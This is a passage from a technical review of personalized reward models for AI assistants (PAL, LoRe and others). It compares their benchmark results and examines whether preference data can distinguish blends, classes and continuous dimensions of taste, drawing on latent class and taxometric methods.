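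PAL learns the map and the prototypes from everybody's answers. For a new user, it keeps both fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the user has answered anything, Chen and colleagues suggest using existing users' average weights, which makes the new user start at the centroid. In the ten-person example with prototypes at 0.2 and 0.9, the average weights are 66% and 34%, which give an ideal length of 0.44.

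### How many answers each person must give

Fitting K weights should take fewer answers than fitting a whole ideal point with D coordinates. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for PAL-A with a linear map. If N people each answer m comparisons, the expected loss exceeds the lowest that any model of this form could reach by at most about

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

ignoring constants and logarithms. When N is at least about D², this shrinks to √(K/m). Earlier work without prototypes had √(D/m). The number of answers needed per person therefore grows with the number of prototypes instead of the size of the embedding. For new users the bound is

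√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m)

The first term measures how well the map and prototypes carry over to new people, and only training on more people reduces it. The second falls as the new user answers more questions, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

The theorem assumes far more people than PRISM's 1,500 participants, since D² is about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. PAL may work well with far fewer people, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound also measures the gap to the best model of the same form. If a person's ideal is outside the hull of the prototypes, even that model misses it, and more answers won't help.

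### PAL's own tests

Chen and colleagues used a version of a dataset of paired Reddit post summaries in which the labels come from the length of the summaries instead of from people's choices. A majority group prefers the longer summary and a minority group prefers the shorter one.

| Model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized model, one profile per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
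| PAL-B, small network on a frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL had two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user. The rival personalized model treats all new users alike, so the 36-point gap is between a method that adapts to new users and one that doesn't. The task is also about as easy as personalization can be, because users fall into exactly two groups that disagree about one visible feature.

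Results were different on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's real choices between two generated images. On test pairs that didn't overlap with the training data, PAL-B correctly predicted 70.0% of choices and the previous best model 68.0%, although PAL-B trained only about 6 million parameters and the other model about 1 billion. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the earlier models even with K = 1, when everyone has the same prototype, so the improvement doesn't depend on describing differences between people.

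One test of PAL used tinted images to create two groups, one that preferred red tones and one that preferred blue. With the strongest mix of tinted images, PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single model. So PAL finds clear groups when they exist, but the preferences in Pick-a-Pic showed little grouping.

A fixed set of prototypes fails new users outside the hull, so Chen and colleagues propose that future versions keep learning prototypes as people arrive. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) raise a similar objection to any fixed set of reward models in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They instead train a transformer to infer a new person's reward from examples. They prove that a simple one-layer version stays wrong about some people no matter how many choices it is given, and they correct this by adding response times, which indicate how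 strong a preference is.

### LoRe: a few reward functions for everyone

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an older idea in recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each item and a score in every cell. If people's tastes have a few common ingredients, the table is approximately the product of two much smaller ones, which hold each person's weights and each ingredient's score for every item. An assistant can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, so LoRe replaces the second table with B reward functions that can score any text:

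rᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁R₁(x) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x)

The w's are membership weights, as in PAL. In the tests, each basis reward Rₖ is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a frozen embedding. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of the formula that calculates the basis rewards in a more complicated way.

LoRe fits the basis rewards and each person's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It averages the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone with five comparisons influences the basis as much as someone with 500. PAL sums the loss over all comparisons, which gives prolific annotators more influence. In both methods, a large group still has more influence than a small one.

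For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and finds the weights that best explain a few comparisons. With very few comparisons, these weights can be extreme. Suppose a user has made one choice, and three basis rewards favor the chosen response by 2, 1 and −1 points. The best-fitting weights are 100%, 0% and 0%, because any other blend makes the choice less probable. Shrinkage would do the opposite and keep the user close to the center. In practice, the fitting program may stop before it reaches 100%, and further choices that favor different basis rewards will spread the weights.

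With five basis rewards and 643 people, LoRe has about 24,000 trainable parameters, while the version of PAL that Bose and colleagues tested has about 2.4 million.

### Are the prototypes extreme?

Archetypal analysis builds each archetype from real people, and its best solutions put archetypes at the edge of the population. PAL and LoRe have no such rule. They are trained only to predict choices, so a prototype can end up inside the population, at its edge or far beyond it.

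When prototypes are too close together, some people fall outside the hull, and the errors in predicting their choices push the prototypes apart. This stops once everyone is inside. The table shows three pairs of prototypes that give all ten people exactly the right ideal length.

| Prototypes | Six people at 0.2 | One person at 0.5 | Three people at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 100% / 0% | 57% / 43% | 0% / 100% |
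| 0 and 1 | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 10% / 90% |
| −1 and 2 | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% | 37% / 63% |

All three models make identical predictions, but in the last row, two sharply divided camps look like moderates who lean slightly in different directions. The three people at 0.9 appear to be more than a third "short type". An analyst who reads those weights as a description of the population would underestimate how divided it is.

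*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRe's structure and calculates the weights with a softmax, a common formula whose outputs always add up to one and are never exactly zero. Nobody can then be 100% one type, so the prototypes have to be at least slightly more extreme than the people they describe.

Two of LoRe's basis rewards can also rank every response in the same order and differ only in scale. If R₂ is three times R₁, for example, a person's weights on them determine only how consistently that person chooses the higher-ranked response. Before describing a basis reward as a type of person, developers should check whether anyone has a weight close to 100% on it and read what that person chose.

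### The four-way comparison

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL, PAL and a single reward model on three datasets. All four methods used the same frozen embeddings. In each dataset, half the people supplied training data and the other half were newcomers with a few comparisons each.

- PersonalLLM has 2,000 simulated users. Known users supplied 45 comparisons each and new users nine.
- The Reddit summaries came with the real choices of 40 paid workers. The table uses 100 comparisons from each known worker and 50 from each new one.
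- PRISM has 1,286 real users, after the researchers removed people with fewer than six conversations. Each supplied about four comparisons for fitting.

The table shows the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over known and new users.

| Data | Single model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
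| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

LoRe scored highest on every test, and its lead was largest where each person had supplied little data. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8% of choices for known users but only 59.0% for new ones, below the single model's 61.0%. PAL probably overfit, since it had to learn about 2.4 million parameters from roughly 2,500 comparisons. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups.

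On summaries from the same dataset, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices in the earlier test, where the labels were based on summary length, but 64.9% in the Reddit row, where they came from real workers. The two tests used different language models and numbers of comparisons, but most of the drop probably comes from replacing two neatly defined groups with real people.

### Simulated users who are already blends

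PersonalLLM is the only one of the three datasets in which each user's true preferences are known, because its users are simulated. It has about 10,400 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models have scored every response. Each simulated user has ten random weights that sum to one, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores.

This is LoRe's own formula with ten basis rewards. Every simulated user is inside the hull of the ten reward models, so a blend can express every user's preferences. If the users had followed an ideal-point model, or had wanted one style for some topics and the opposite style for others, blending reward functions would have had less of an advantage.

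The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to draw random shares that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. Bose and colleagues used 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and called the last setting "near uniform". We can check this by adding up the squares of a user's weights. The total is 1 if one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten have equal weight. If the distribution treats the ten models alike, as its single α suggests, the expected total is

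(α + 1) / (10α + 1)

| α | Label | Expected sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Very diverse | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | Moderately diverse | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | Near uniform | 0.55 |
| (equal weights) | – | 0.10 |

Even the "near uniform" users have very uneven weights. Their total of 0.55 is what a user would have with about two-thirds of their weight on one model and one-third on another. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows a single reward model, so the population consists of ten latent classes. A latent class model would be the natural alternative to test there, but the comparison doesn't include one.

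Equal treatment also gives each reward model about a tenth of the users. The data therefore has no small minority, and PersonalLLM can't test whether a method would find one. For each prompt, a user compares their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses of the eight and always chooses the higher-scoring one. Real users often have to choose between two responses they like about equally, and they sometimes change their minds.

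### A single model wins on contested pairs

Ryan and colleagues tried to use data from real people to build a benchmark on which personalization would matter. They started with PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous assistants, and kept people with at least five comparisons. They then used a language model to select questions whose best answer could depend on who is asking. Finally, they kept pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM users.

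The single model was still clearly more accurate on PRISM. It predicted 62% of choices with a 3-billion-parameter language model and 64% with an 8-billion-parameter one, while PAL predicted 56.8% and 54.2%. On Chatbot Arena, the single model scored 69.0% and 68.3%, PAL 60.6% and 56.7%, and VPL 56.7% and 54.9%. The Chatbot Arena figures are uncertain by more than five points either way.

The single model's larger training set probably explains some of this. It contained every comparison not used for testing, including those the filters had removed and other choices by the people being tested. The last filter may also select pairs whose two responses are almost equally good, since AI judges can disagree about those too. People's choices between such responses will be mostly noise, so knowing the person won't help much. Even so, the result suggests that developers with limited data may gain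 more from fitting one model well than from dividing their data among individuals.

### Reruns in 2026

In 2026, at least three groups repeated the four-way comparison on some of the same datasets. Cai, Li and colleagues, in *One Adapts to Any*, used frozen embeddings like those in the original comparison. Lee and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as part of each reward model. Xu and colleagues used frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model for LoRe and the single model. The table gives accuracy for new users only.

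| Data | Tested by | Single model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
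| Reddit summaries | Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 59.7% |

Neither rerun reproduced LoRe's 71% on PRISM, and in both LoRe did slightly worse than the single model. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe beat the single model in all four tests, by 0.8 to 6.2 points. It plausibly did better there than on PRISM because each new Reddit worker supplied 50 comparisons, many more than most PRISM users did. On PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues found that the single model beat VPL, PAL and LoRe, even though the simulated users fit LoRe's assumptions perfectly. Training the language model helped the single model more than it helped LoRe.

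Some of the scores depend more on the test than on the method. Xu and colleagues ran VPL and PAL with the small, older language models in their original code, GPT-2 and OPT-350M, so the low scores in that row don't show that blending ideal points or encoding users works badly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests a different version of PAL, with newer language models, and notes that the original stores weights only for people in the training data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that VPL predicted 50% of choices on PersonalLLM, no better than guessing, while other groups report 86% or more. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), where the task was to pick the most suitable of 64 texts for each user, VPL did better than PAL and LoRe.

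Every group in the table introduced its own method, and that method came first in the group's tests. Researchers usually know best how to tune what they built, so the most trustworthy findings are those that don't favor the group reporting them, such as the single model's strong performance.

### What the newer methods add

Cai and colleagues keep LoRe's blend of reward functions but change how newcomers start. Their method learns one set of starting weights for everyone, chosen so that a single small adjustment suits as many people as possible, whereas LoRe fits each new person's weights separately. This again describes people as deviations from a typical person, but with weights in place of ideal points. On PRISM, the method predicted 64.9% of new users' choices. Without the learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's. The best version of the blend on that dataset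 therefore treats newcomers as nearly typical people, and it beats the single model by less than a percentage point.

Xu and colleagues keep LoRe's structure but train it on more data. Their method estimates whether each user would like responses that nobody has compared, then trains on the confident guesses as if they were real answers. A reward model's scores for different prompts aren't normally comparable, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair doesn't change the prediction. The method therefore penalizes pairs whose average score is far from zero. Without this penalty, training on the guesses reduced accuracy for known users by 3 to 6.5 points. With it, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

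They also tested the methods on 38 frequent users of Chatbot Arena. For the 19 new users among them, the single model predicted 78.1% of choices correctly, LoRe 78.4% and the new method 81.0%. With so few users, LoRe's 0.3-point lead over the single model is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Both groups needed few basis rewards. Cai and colleagues used two and found no noticeable gain from more. Xu and colleagues used two for Chatbot Arena, the Reddit summaries and the least diverse version of PersonalLLM. On that version of PersonalLLM, two were enough to predict 95.5% of new users' choices, even though the simulated users were blends of ten reward models, which presumably agree about most pairs. With two basis rewards and weights that sum to one, a single number describes each person, so the model is also a continuous one-dimensional model. Lee and colleagues got their best results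 with eight or 12 basis rewards, depending on the dataset, but performance fell only slightly when they added more.

### What average accuracy hides

Most of these tests report one average over all users, which can hide very poor predictions for a minority. Suppose a tenth of users disagree with everyone else on one pair in five. A single model that always predicts the majority's choice is right 100% of the time for the majority and 80% of the time for the minority, so its average accuracy is 98%. A perfect model would score only two points higher, a difference that researchers might dismiss as small.

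Cai and colleagues found that on PRISM, every earlier method did worse than guessing for the users it served worst. Their own method gives extra weight in training to users with high losses. Among new users, it still predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the worst-served 10%, 43.9% for the worst-served 20% and 53.2% for the worst-served half. Without the extra weight, the figure for the worst-served 10% was 0.7 percentage points lower.

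Chance alone could produce those numbers. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, each user has about nine test comparisons. Suppose everyone has exactly nine, and a model is equally accurate for all users, with a 65% chance of predicting each choice. Some users will still have low scores by bad luck. Average accuracy would be 37% for the worst-scoring 10% of users, 42% for the worst 20% and 53% for the worst half. These averages are close to the reported figures.

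The Reddit summaries are better suited to this question because each worker has well over a thousand test comparisons, so chance has little effect on their measured accuracy. Cai and colleagues found that earlier methods' accuracy dropped sharply for the hardest-to-predict workers there too. But the worst 10% of 20 workers is only two people, who may be hard to predict because they have unusual tastes or because they answer inconsistently. Asking them some of the same questions again would help distinguish these explanations.

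A direct test of accuracy for minorities would define the group before looking at the errors. Researchers could include a group that makes up 3% of simulated users, or identify real people who say in advance that they want something unusual, and then report accuracy on the pairs where that group and the majority disagree. PRISM would allow the test with real people, since its participants described what they wanted from an assistant before they rated any responses.

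## When the data can tell the representations apart

A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its parameters uniquely. Many preference models are not identifiable, so two analysts can fit the same answers equally well but describe the population differently, and collecting more data of the same kind would not show which description is right.

### One model in several coordinate systems

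Blends and deviations can be the same model written in different coordinates. Put everybody's profiles in a table P, with one row per person. A blend model writes the table as a product:

P = WR

Each row of W holds one person's membership weights, and each row of R is a reference profile. For any invertible matrix T, it is also true that

P = (WT)(T⁻¹R)

The new weights WT and the new reference profiles T⁻¹R give everybody the same profile as before, so they predict the same choices.

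This is why prototypes at 0 and 1 described the ten people just as well as prototypes at 0.2 and 0.9. The matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) converts the first pair into the second, because 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Another choice of T turns the blend into a center plus deviations. If w is a person's share in the long type, their ideal length is

0.2 + 0.7w = 0.44 + 0.7(w − 0.343)

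Here 0.44 is the centroid and 0.343 is the average share in the long type. More generally, k reference profiles correspond to a center and k − 1 dimensions of deviation, as long as no profile is redundant.

A dimensional model can also be converted into a blend model. If people's profiles vary along two dimensions, some triangle contains them all, and each person's profile is a blend of the three reference profiles at its corners. Saying that people are blends therefore rules out very little unless the analyst limits where the reference profiles can be. Grade of membership models have one such limit built in, because their profiles are probabilities and must stay between 0 and 1.

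Equivalent models can still give different estimates for people with few answers, because fitting programs often pull those estimates toward a default. A program that pulls deviations toward zero moves a newcomer's estimate toward 0.44. A program that pulls membership weights toward an even split moves that estimate toward 0.55 if the references are 0.2 and 0.9, but toward 0.5 if they are 0 and 1.

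### Conditions that select one set of reference profiles

Analysts can add a condition that leaves only one solution. Archetypal analysis builds its references from real people, so in the example they must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, and a narrower range would leave someone out. A smallest-volume condition requires the most compact set of references whose blends cover everyone, which on a line is the shortest segment. A pure-case condition requires at least one person to belong entirely to each reference profile. All three conditions give 0.2 and 0.9 as the references.

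In two dimensions, these criteria don't always identify a single set of reference profiles. Suppose four people are at the corners of a square and the analyst wants three profiles. Rotating the square by 90 degrees leaves the set of four points unchanged but moves every triangle. Rotating the smallest triangle around the four people therefore gives a different triangle of the same size, and rotating the best set of three archetypes inside the square gives another set that fits equally well. The pure-case condition has no solution, because a triangle with a person at each corner leaves out the fourth.

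Chen and Gu prove that, in a grade of membership model, if some profile has no full member and no answer probability in the profiles is exactly 0 or 1, another set of profiles and weights gives everyone the same answer probabilities. If every profile has a full member and the profiles are linearly independent, the solution is unique among those in which every profile has a full member. The analyst still has to rule out other solutions by assumption. If the true types were at 0 and 1 but nobody in the sample was a full member of either, all three conditions would return 0.2 and 0.9, and these ten people's answers would not reveal the mistake.

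One of Chen and Gu's examples has four yes/no questions and three profiles. Two of the profiles are opposites, so wherever one has a 20% chance of saying yes, the other has an 80% chance. The third has a 50% chance on every question. An even blend of the two opposites has the same answer probabilities as a full member of the third profile, so we can't tell from the answers whether moderates are a type of their own or a mixture of two extremes.

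Chen and Gu's method estimates the profiles by representing people as points and looking for full members at the corners of the cloud. It picks the person farthest from the origin, removes that direction from everybody's position, and repeats until it has one person per profile. Noise can push an ordinary person far out, so the method first drops distant people who have few close neighbors. A real minority of one or two people would look just like noise, so the method could drop them before they can define a profile.

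### Rewriting a blend as classes

A latent class model with enough classes can also reproduce a blend. Erosheva and colleagues prove that a grade of membership model with K profiles and J questions is equivalent to a latent class model with K^J classes.

The proof uses the idea that a person draws a profile for each question and answers as a full member of it would. Take two profiles and two questions. A person's weights are w₁ and w₂, the profiles' chances of giving a particular answer to one question are a₁ and a₂, and their chances for the other question are b₁ and b₂. The chance of giving both answers is

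(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) = w₁²a₁b₁ + w₁w₂a₁b₂ + w₂w₁a₂b₁ + w₂²a₂b₂

Each term on the right has the form of a latent class. For example, a₁b₂ is the chance of both answers for someone who draws profile 1 for one question and profile 2 for the other. Averaging over the population turns the products of weights into class sizes. With J questions, there are K^J terms, one for each possible list of J draws.

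The information about blending is in the class sizes. If everyone is half one profile and half the other, each of the four classes contains 25% of people. If instead half the population belongs fully to each profile, the two mixed classes are empty and the other two contain 50% each.

For the disability survey's 16 questions, two profiles would give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classes, and the final model's eight profiles give about 281 trillion. The model tightly constrains these classes. With two profiles, all 65,536 share the same 32 answer probabilities, and a class's size depends only on how many questions it assigns to each profile.

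An analyst who can add classes without limit can always match a blend, so a good fit can't prove that membership comes in degrees. Comparing models with equal numbers of classes and profiles is more informative. A latent class model with K classes is a grade of membership model with K profiles in which every weight is 0 or 1, so the comparison tests whether allowing weights between 0 and 1 improves the fit.

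Data can also refute more specific claims. If a single scale from healthy to disabled explained the survey answers, then among people with similar answers to the other questions, difficulty with one activity should never make difficulty with another less likely. Erosheva and colleagues found violations of this rule, so they rejected the single scale. The violations also ruled out the two-profile blend, because it too described each person by a single number, their position between the "healthy" and "disabled" profiles.

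Measures of fit were less reliable at finding the number of profiles. Erosheva and colleagues simulated 5,000 people from 3 profiles and another 5,000 from 7, then tried six methods of choosing the number. For the 3-profile data, two methods gave the correct number, two gave 2, and two gave 5. For the 7-profile data, four gave the correct number, one gave 5, and one gave 9. Only two methods were correct for both datasets, even though the simulated data followed the model exactly.

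### Two classes or one continuous dimension

Correlations between answers can't distinguish two classes from one continuous factor. In the factor analysis example, liking for long answers and liking for formal answers had loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, so their correlation was 0.48. In a model with two classes, where answers are independent within each class, the covariance between questions j and k is

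π(1 − π) × δⱼ × δₖ

Here π is the share of people in one class, and δⱼ is the gap between the two classes' average answers to question j. With equal classes and gaps of 1.6 and 1.2, the covariance is 0.25 × 1.6 × 1.2, or 0.48 again. Setting each gap to the loading divided by √(π(1 − π)) reproduces the covariances for any number of questions.

The factor model and the two-class model imply different distributions of people's total scores. Suppose we add up each person's answers about length, formality and jokes, reversing the one about jokes because its loading is −0.5. If the factor and the noise are normal, 20% of people are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average total, compared with 13% if there are two equal classes and normal noise. Under the factor model, 4.6% of people are more than two standard deviations from the average, compared with 2.0% under the two-class model.

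Detecting this difference may take a large sample. The standard error of the 20% figure is four percentage points with 100 people and 1.3 with 1,000.

Halpin and co-authors also found, in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011), that when the data fit a single normal factor, the best-fitting two-class model reproduces the variances of the answers but underestimates their covariances. This is probably because classes far enough apart to match the covariances would leave too few people in the middle. Analysts can check for this by comparing a class model's covariances with the observed ones.

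These checks test the shape of the distribution, but they don't distinguish class models from continuous models in general. A model whose factor takes only two values is a two-class model, and even a normally distributed factor can produce two separate groups if a flexible rule converts it into preferences.

### What anonymous comparisons lose

So far, we have assumed that each person answers several questions. If each person makes only one comparison, or the dataset doesn't record who made which, we can learn much less about their tastes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that we cannot in general recover the distribution of tastes from such data, even with infinitely many people.

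In their counterexample, half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. For any pair of responses, if one half picks A with probability p, the other half picks it with probability 1 − p. The population therefore splits evenly on every pair, as it would if nobody had any preference.

The same thing can happen when the camps are unequal. Suppose 60% of people have one set of tastes and 40% have the opposite. The chance that a random person picks A is

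0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.8 × ½

The right side describes a population in which 20% have the first set of tastes and 80% are indifferent. The comparisons are therefore consistent with there being no 40% minority.

In the table, the short type gives short, medium and long answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the long type gives them scores of −2, 0 and 2.

| Population | Prefer short to medium | Prefer short to long | First choice of three: short / medium / long |
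|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 50% short type, 50% long type | 50% | 50% | 44% / 12% / 44% |
| 60% short type, 40% long type | 58% | 60% | 53% / 12% / 36% |
| 20% short type, 80% indifferent | 58% | 60% | 44% / 29% / 27% |

Asking people to choose among three responses separates all four populations. When there are two opposed camps, few people choose the medium answer. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors that one three-way choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of tastes. The theorem requires infinitely many people and enough variety in the responses they see. It also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may not be true of an AI assistant's responses.

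However, pairwise comparisons can identify almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. Scores and group sizes drawn at random would practically never produce an exception. One exception is two groups with exactly opposite tastes, and groups with nearly opposite tastes may be identifiable only with an enormous sample.

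Two groups of unknown size also can't be identified from pairwise comparisons of fewer than five responses if each response can have any score. Four responses give six pairs, but there are seven unknowns: three score differences for each group, plus the share of people in one group. Five responses give ten pairs and nine unknowns.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough even to determine which response has the higher average score. Suppose 60% of people favor A by two points and 40% favor B by four. A wins 54% of comparisons, the same share as if everyone favored A by 0.14 points. But in the divided population, B's average score is 0.4 points higher.

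### Several answers from each person

The problem is just as severe for a single question. Saravanan and colleagues calculate exactly which populations could produce a given split. If 70% of anonymous answers favor A, the measure of lasting disagreement, τ, could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of people could have no preference.

The remedies described earlier are to repeat questions to estimate τ and let people abstain to detect missing preferences. If 100 people answer a question twice, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.1. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three cases with the same anonymous splits, where the right action was to average out noise, personalize the response, or ask people for more information. Repeated answers alone couldn't distinguish noise from missing preferences, and abstentions alone couldn't distinguish noise from lasting disagreement. Together,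 they reliably identified the right action.

But τ measures only the amount of lasting disagreement, not its shape. For example, two populations have the same τ if people's chances of picking A are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in one, while the other has two equal classes, one that picks A 21% of the time and one that picks it 79% of the time. A blend of an "always A" type and an "always B" type would produce the first population if people's shares of the two types were spread evenly.

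| Answers per person | Pattern | Even spread | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both the same | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | All the same | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Two for A, two for B | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | Five for A, five for B | 9% | 3% |

With up to three answers per person, every pattern of answers is equally common in both populations, so surveying more people wouldn't help tell them apart. If p is a person's chance of picking A, then m answers from each person determine only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵐ, and these two populations have the same averages up to p³. A fourth answer per person makes it possible to tell them apart, and ten answers make it much easier.

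### Longer rankings

Rankings help for a similar reason, since they show which preferences go together. The MoPLEx study by Li and colleagues gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If people rank only two or three of the responses, the two populations produce the same results. Rankings of all four distinguish them, because people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population and D to C in the second.

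A ranking of all four responses reveals the link between a person's choice of A or B and their choice of C or D. Two comparisons by the same person, one for each pair, would also reveal it. Recording who made each comparison can therefore sometimes replace a longer ranking.

Li and colleagues state that identification can fail when the number of groups is more than half the number of responses in each ranking. They adapt this result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves it by constructing populations that cannot be distinguished using any ranking data.

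In their construction, every group is indifferent among all responses but one, and the groups differ only in how much they like that one. Only that response's position in a ranking is therefore informative. With 2k − 1 responses, a list of 2k − 1 probabilities, one for each position, fully describes a group's rankings. If there are 2k such groups, there are more lists than entries in each list, so some weighted combination of the lists adds up to zero. Zhao and colleagues show that k of the weights can be positive and k negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different populations of k groups that produce the same distribution of rankings.

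This limit affects a published analysis of an Irish election, which used rankings of five candidates to divide voters into four blocs. When there are five candidates, identification can fail with as few as three groups. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the rankings equally well, though they don't show that the published blocs are wrong.

The limit may apply only to unusual populations. Zhao and colleagues prove that two groups are always identifiable from rankings of four or more responses. They also prove that rankings of ten responses can identify up to 24 groups for almost all scores and group sizes, though there are exceptions with six or more groups.

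Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length by training a language model on synthetic rankings from two to four groups. With pairs, the model sorted rankings from three or four groups no better than chance, but it recovered the groups when the rankings were longer. Identifiability may not be the only reason pairs failed, because even an analyst who knew every group's profile exactly often could not tell which group a single comparison came from.

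MoPLEx lengthens short rankings with generated responses. Li and colleagues prove that adding at least as many responses as there are groups can make the mixture identifiable, if the added responses have distinct scores in every group. But annotators never judge these responses, so the extra information comes from assumptions about how people would rank them. Adding them improved prediction, raising accuracy on UltraFeedback from 70.7% to 75.0%, but showing that the groups are real would require new answers from the same people.

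### Modeling choices and empirical claims

A claim about a population is empirical only if it holds in every model that fits the data equally well. The claim that three of the ten people pick an answer of length 0.6 over one of length 0.3 about 94% of the time meets this condition. The claim that three of the ten people are 100% long type does not, because the same three people are 90% long type when the references are 0 and 1.

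The positions of the reference profiles are therefore a modeling choice, as is writing a blend as a very large set of classes. How much people persistently disagree and whether there is a gap between two camps are empirical questions, though the second may take four or more answers per person to settle.

Developers reporting on a minority should therefore say how many people are in it and what they choose in specific comparisons, not only what their membership weights are.

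## What personality and consumer data show

Psychologists have tested for decades whether gaps separate groups of people, mostly in studies of personality and mental disorders. Market researchers have compared class models with continuous models using data on people's choices between products. Both fields have made mistakes that developers of reward models could repeat.

### How taxometric tests work

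Taxometric tests check whether measurements look more like the product of discrete groups or of a continuous dimension. The psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed them, at first to test Meehl's conjecture that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct category.

One common procedure is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". The analyst sorts people by one measurement, cuts the list at some point, and subtracts the average score on a second measurement below the cut from the average above it. Repeating this for many cuts gives a curve.

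In the earlier factor analysis example, liking for long answers and liking for formal answers correlated at 0.48, whether people varied along one normal factor or belonged to two equal classes. MAMBAC distinguishes these two cases. The table shows the gap in liking for formal answers, in standard deviations.

| Cut on liking for long answers | One continuous factor | Two equal classes |
|---|---|---|
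| At the average | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.17 | 0.61 |

With two classes, the gap is widest when the cut falls between them. With a continuous factor, it is narrowest in the middle.

Real curves are messier, and very skewed answers can make a continuous population look as if it contained a small class. Early researchers judged the curves by eye. In 2007, Ruscio and co-authors introduced a comparison with simulated data:

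1. Calculate the curve for the real data.
2. Simulate one population with a continuous dimension and another with two groups, matching both to the real data.
3. Calculate the curve for each simulated population.
4. Measure how far the real curve is from each simulated one.

The result is an index between 0 and 1:

index = distance from continuous / (distance from continuous + distance from categorical)

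If the real curve is 0.02 from the continuous simulation and 0.08 from the categorical one, the index is 0.2. Researchers treat values below 0.45 as evidence for a continuous dimension, values above 0.55 as evidence for groups, and values in between as ambiguous. On simulated data with a known structure, averaging the index over several procedures gave the right answer 99.4% of the time.

### Mostly continuous, with some exceptions

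In *Dimensions over categories* (2020), Haslam, McGrath and colleagues collected 317 findings based on this index from 183 articles. Of these, 240 supported continuous dimensions, 53 supported categories, and 24 were ambiguous. None of the 17 areas they examined clearly favored categories. The evidence for continuous dimensions was strong in normal personality, mood and anxiety disorders, and a mixed area that included racist attitudes and interest in science.

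Only 17% of findings that used the simulated comparison favored groups, compared with 58% of those that didn't. For schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia, one of 11 findings that used the comparison favored groups, compared with 29 of 33 that didn't.

Haslam and colleagues doubt that the tests are missing small groups. Larger samples were no more likely to produce categorical results, and clinical samples, where people with a disorder are common, gave nearly the same average index as community samples (0.40 and 0.41). This is weaker evidence against a minority of 3%, which would have only about 29 members in a sample of typical size.

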